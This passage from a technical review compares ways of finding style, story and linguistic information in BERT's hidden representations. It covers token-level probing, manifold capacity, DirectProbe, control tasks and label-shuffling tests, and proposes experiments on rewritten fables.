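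The same thing happens with the ten stories and ten styles. If the vectors had 20 dimensions, one for each story and one for each style, the GDV after scaling would be −0.24 for both groupings. If story and style were each spread evenly over all the dimensions, the GDV would be −0.68 for story and −0.004 for style. A linear probe would separate the styles perfectly in both cases. We would have to measure which case is closer to BERT, but nothing in BERT's training requires a feature to have its own dimension.

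### Which tokens hold the information

Both rewriting studies used only the [CLS] vector, so they could also have missed information that BERT stores elsewhere. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, examined which tokens hold that information. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence except [CLS], trained a classifier on the average at each layer of BERT-base, and calculated how much each token contributed to the correct answer. They took their sentences from five of the ten tasks in Jawahar and colleagues' study.

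The contributions were concentrated in a few tokens, particularly in the higher layers. Information about sentence length was mostly in the full stop and the separator token at the end. The most important tokens for tense were word endings such as "-ed" and "-s", and those for the number of the object were "-s" and articles such as "a". Information about whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order was in the words themselves, while for clauses it was in the "and" or "but" between them.

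Mohebbi and colleagues also compared their averages with the [CLS] vector. The table shows percentage accuracy at giving the exact number of words in a sentence and at detecting a pair of swapped words.

| Layer | Length, average | Length, [CLS] | Swapped words, average | Swapped words, [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 88 | 57 | 50 |
| 3 | 89 | 77 | 84 | 65 |
| 5 | 81 | 57 | 88 | 81 |
| 7 | 70 | 39 | 91 | 83 |
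| 9 | 59 | 35 | 91 | 87 |
| 12 | 44 | 25 | 89 | 87 |

The layer at which a property seems to be encoded depends on which vector the classifier uses. Classifiers using the average reached 84% on swapped words at layer 3, while those using [CLS] didn't reach that level until layer 8. For tense, the two vectors were about equally good from layer 5 onwards. For clause order, [CLS] was better by up to 4 points in the last five layers.

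Sentence length is the closest of these properties to a feature of style. Between layers 1 and 7, accuracy on it fell by 21 points with the average and by 49 points with [CLS]. Text types in the fable study were most distinct at layer 1 and least distinct at layer 7, and part of that drop may have come from the [CLS] vector losing surface information that the other tokens still held. The comparison is indirect, because Mohebbi and colleagues used single sentences and trained classifiers, while the fable study used whole texts and distances. Even so, it means that a weak style score for [CLS] at some layer is not evidence that the whole layer has lost the style.

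Averaging is only a partial solution because, if a writer's habits show mainly in a few connecting words, an average over 300 tokens dilutes them. A trained probe can still recover the diluted signal if it is consistent enough, but the signal has very little effect on the distance between averaged vectors.

### Separable classes without clusters

A flat boundary can separate classes even when the members of each class are far apart from one another, as with the ten styles in the invented example. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) measures how easily flat boundaries can separate classes at each layer of BERT and several related models.

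Its measure, manifold capacity, comes from neuroscience. Take $P$ classes of points and assign each whole class at random to one of two sides. With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the sides, and with too few it nearly always fails. If $N_c$ is the number of dimensions at which it succeeds half the time, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_c}$$

For example, if 30 classes need 300 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1. If they need only 150, it is 0.2, and the classes are easier to separate. Capacity is higher when the points of each class occupy a smaller region or vary in fewer directions, or when the class centres are less correlated with each other.

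The classes were individual words, parts of speech, kinds of names and other word-level categories, with 50 examples of each. When a mask symbol hid the word, capacity for most kinds of classes rose with depth, as the layers built up a prediction of the word. When the word was visible, capacity fell with depth, most steeply for classes of individual words. Mixing in context makes the representations of different occurrences of "run" less alike, so the class "run" spreads out.

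This seems to contradict probing studies, in which accuracy on parts of speech generally rises with depth. The researchers reproduced both results on visible words by changing only the amount of training data. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the examples became more accurate in later layers, while one trained on 10% became less accurate. The researchers explain this by looking at words that can be several parts of speech. In later layers, the different uses of each word move apart, such as "run" as a noun and "run" as a verb. Across all words, however, nouns and verbs become more mixed. The researchers' visualisations suggest that the separation within words raises probe accuracy in later layers.

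Styles and stories could behave the same way. Comic and tragic versions of one fable might separate clearly while comic fables as a whole overlap with tragic ones. A probe would then need many examples to learn the styles, and a score based on all distances would not detect them. The best layer for style could also change with the size of the dataset. A study with 70 texts is closer to the 10% condition, which favours early layers, although nobody has tested this for whole texts.

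*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) offers another way to look for separate regions, starting from the labels. The method begins with every example as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups with the same label. It skips a merge if the new group's region would overlap with a group that has a different label. In the last layer of BERT-base, 17 parts of speech ended up in exactly 17 groups, one for each. Part of speech is therefore encoded so that flat boundaries can separate its categories, whether or not their regions are compact. The smallest gap between regions and the accuracy of the best classifier Zhou and Srikumar could find both rose and then fell with depth.

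This test is only useful with many examples. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can almost always separate even 1,000 randomly placed points into two arbitrarily chosen groups, so the datasets of both rewriting studies are too small for the test.

### What a trained probe can add

Researchers who prefer clustering can reasonably object that a probe learns from the labels, so it may create some of the structure attributed to the vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, for example, the word "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." counts as part of a singular name. Their linear probe usually labelled such words correctly, but a small neural network often labelled them as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network had combined two clues, the plural ending and the fact that the word was part of a name, into a category that wasn't evident in the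 vectors themselves.

Probe results can also be unstable. Zhou and Srikumar found that the accuracy of the same classifier, trained on the same data, could vary by up to 8 points between runs on one of their tasks.

The dominant geometry also matters in practice because many programs use the distances directly. Suppose someone searches the 1,000 invented texts for writing in the style of one of them. The nine closest results are rewrites of the same story in the same style. The next 90 tell the same story in other styles, and the first text in the right style about a different story appears only after those. A probe could find the style perfectly, but that is little help to this user. If "encoded" means "available by comparing distances", style is barely encoded here.

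In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) tried to guide a probe without giving it the categories. They see a weakness in both approaches, because trained probes can pick up faint features, while clustering tends to find only the largest differences. Their probe learned only to tell names from other phrases, but it had 32 internal categories it could use in any way that helped. They then compared those categories with the real types of name.

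In BERT-large, the probe created clear groups for dates and organisations but put people together with countries and nationalities. In ELMo, it gave people their own group. The BERT-large groups scored 0.48 for agreement with the real types, where 1 is perfect, while an ordinary probe trained on those types scored 0.87. So BERT contains enough information to tell people from places, but the distinction didn't emerge when the training labels left it out. Experimenters could train a similar probe only to tell rewritten texts from originals, then check whether its internal categories matched the authors.

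Control tasks more directly address the worry that the structure comes from the probe itself. When Hewitt and Liang limited their neural network probe to ten internal units, its selectivity (its lead over the control task) rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point, so experimenters can restrict a probe with little loss of accuracy. Selectivity also showed an effect of training that was barely visible in accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo, so the probe on ELMo depended much less on memorising words.

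*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this kind of control because the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same label in every sentence. The best possible model for such a task memorises each word's label and predicts the most common label for any new word.

This objection is weaker for the rewriting studies. Each combination of story and style, such as *Jane Eyre* in the manner of Saki, has only one correct style label, as it would in a control task. An experimenter could shuffle the ten style labels among the ten versions of each story, giving all rewrites of a combination the same new label. A probe could then succeed only by memorising combinations. With the real labels, it could also learn what Saki's versions of different stories have in common. The difference between the probe's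 scores on the real and shuffled labels would measure that shared style.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a similar control, shuffling the real labels only among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone couldn't explain their results. The average gap was 0.26 to 0.28 for the two models tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For style, the test would be stricter if the probe trained on nine stories and had to recognise the authors in the tenth, because memorised combinations wouldn't help.
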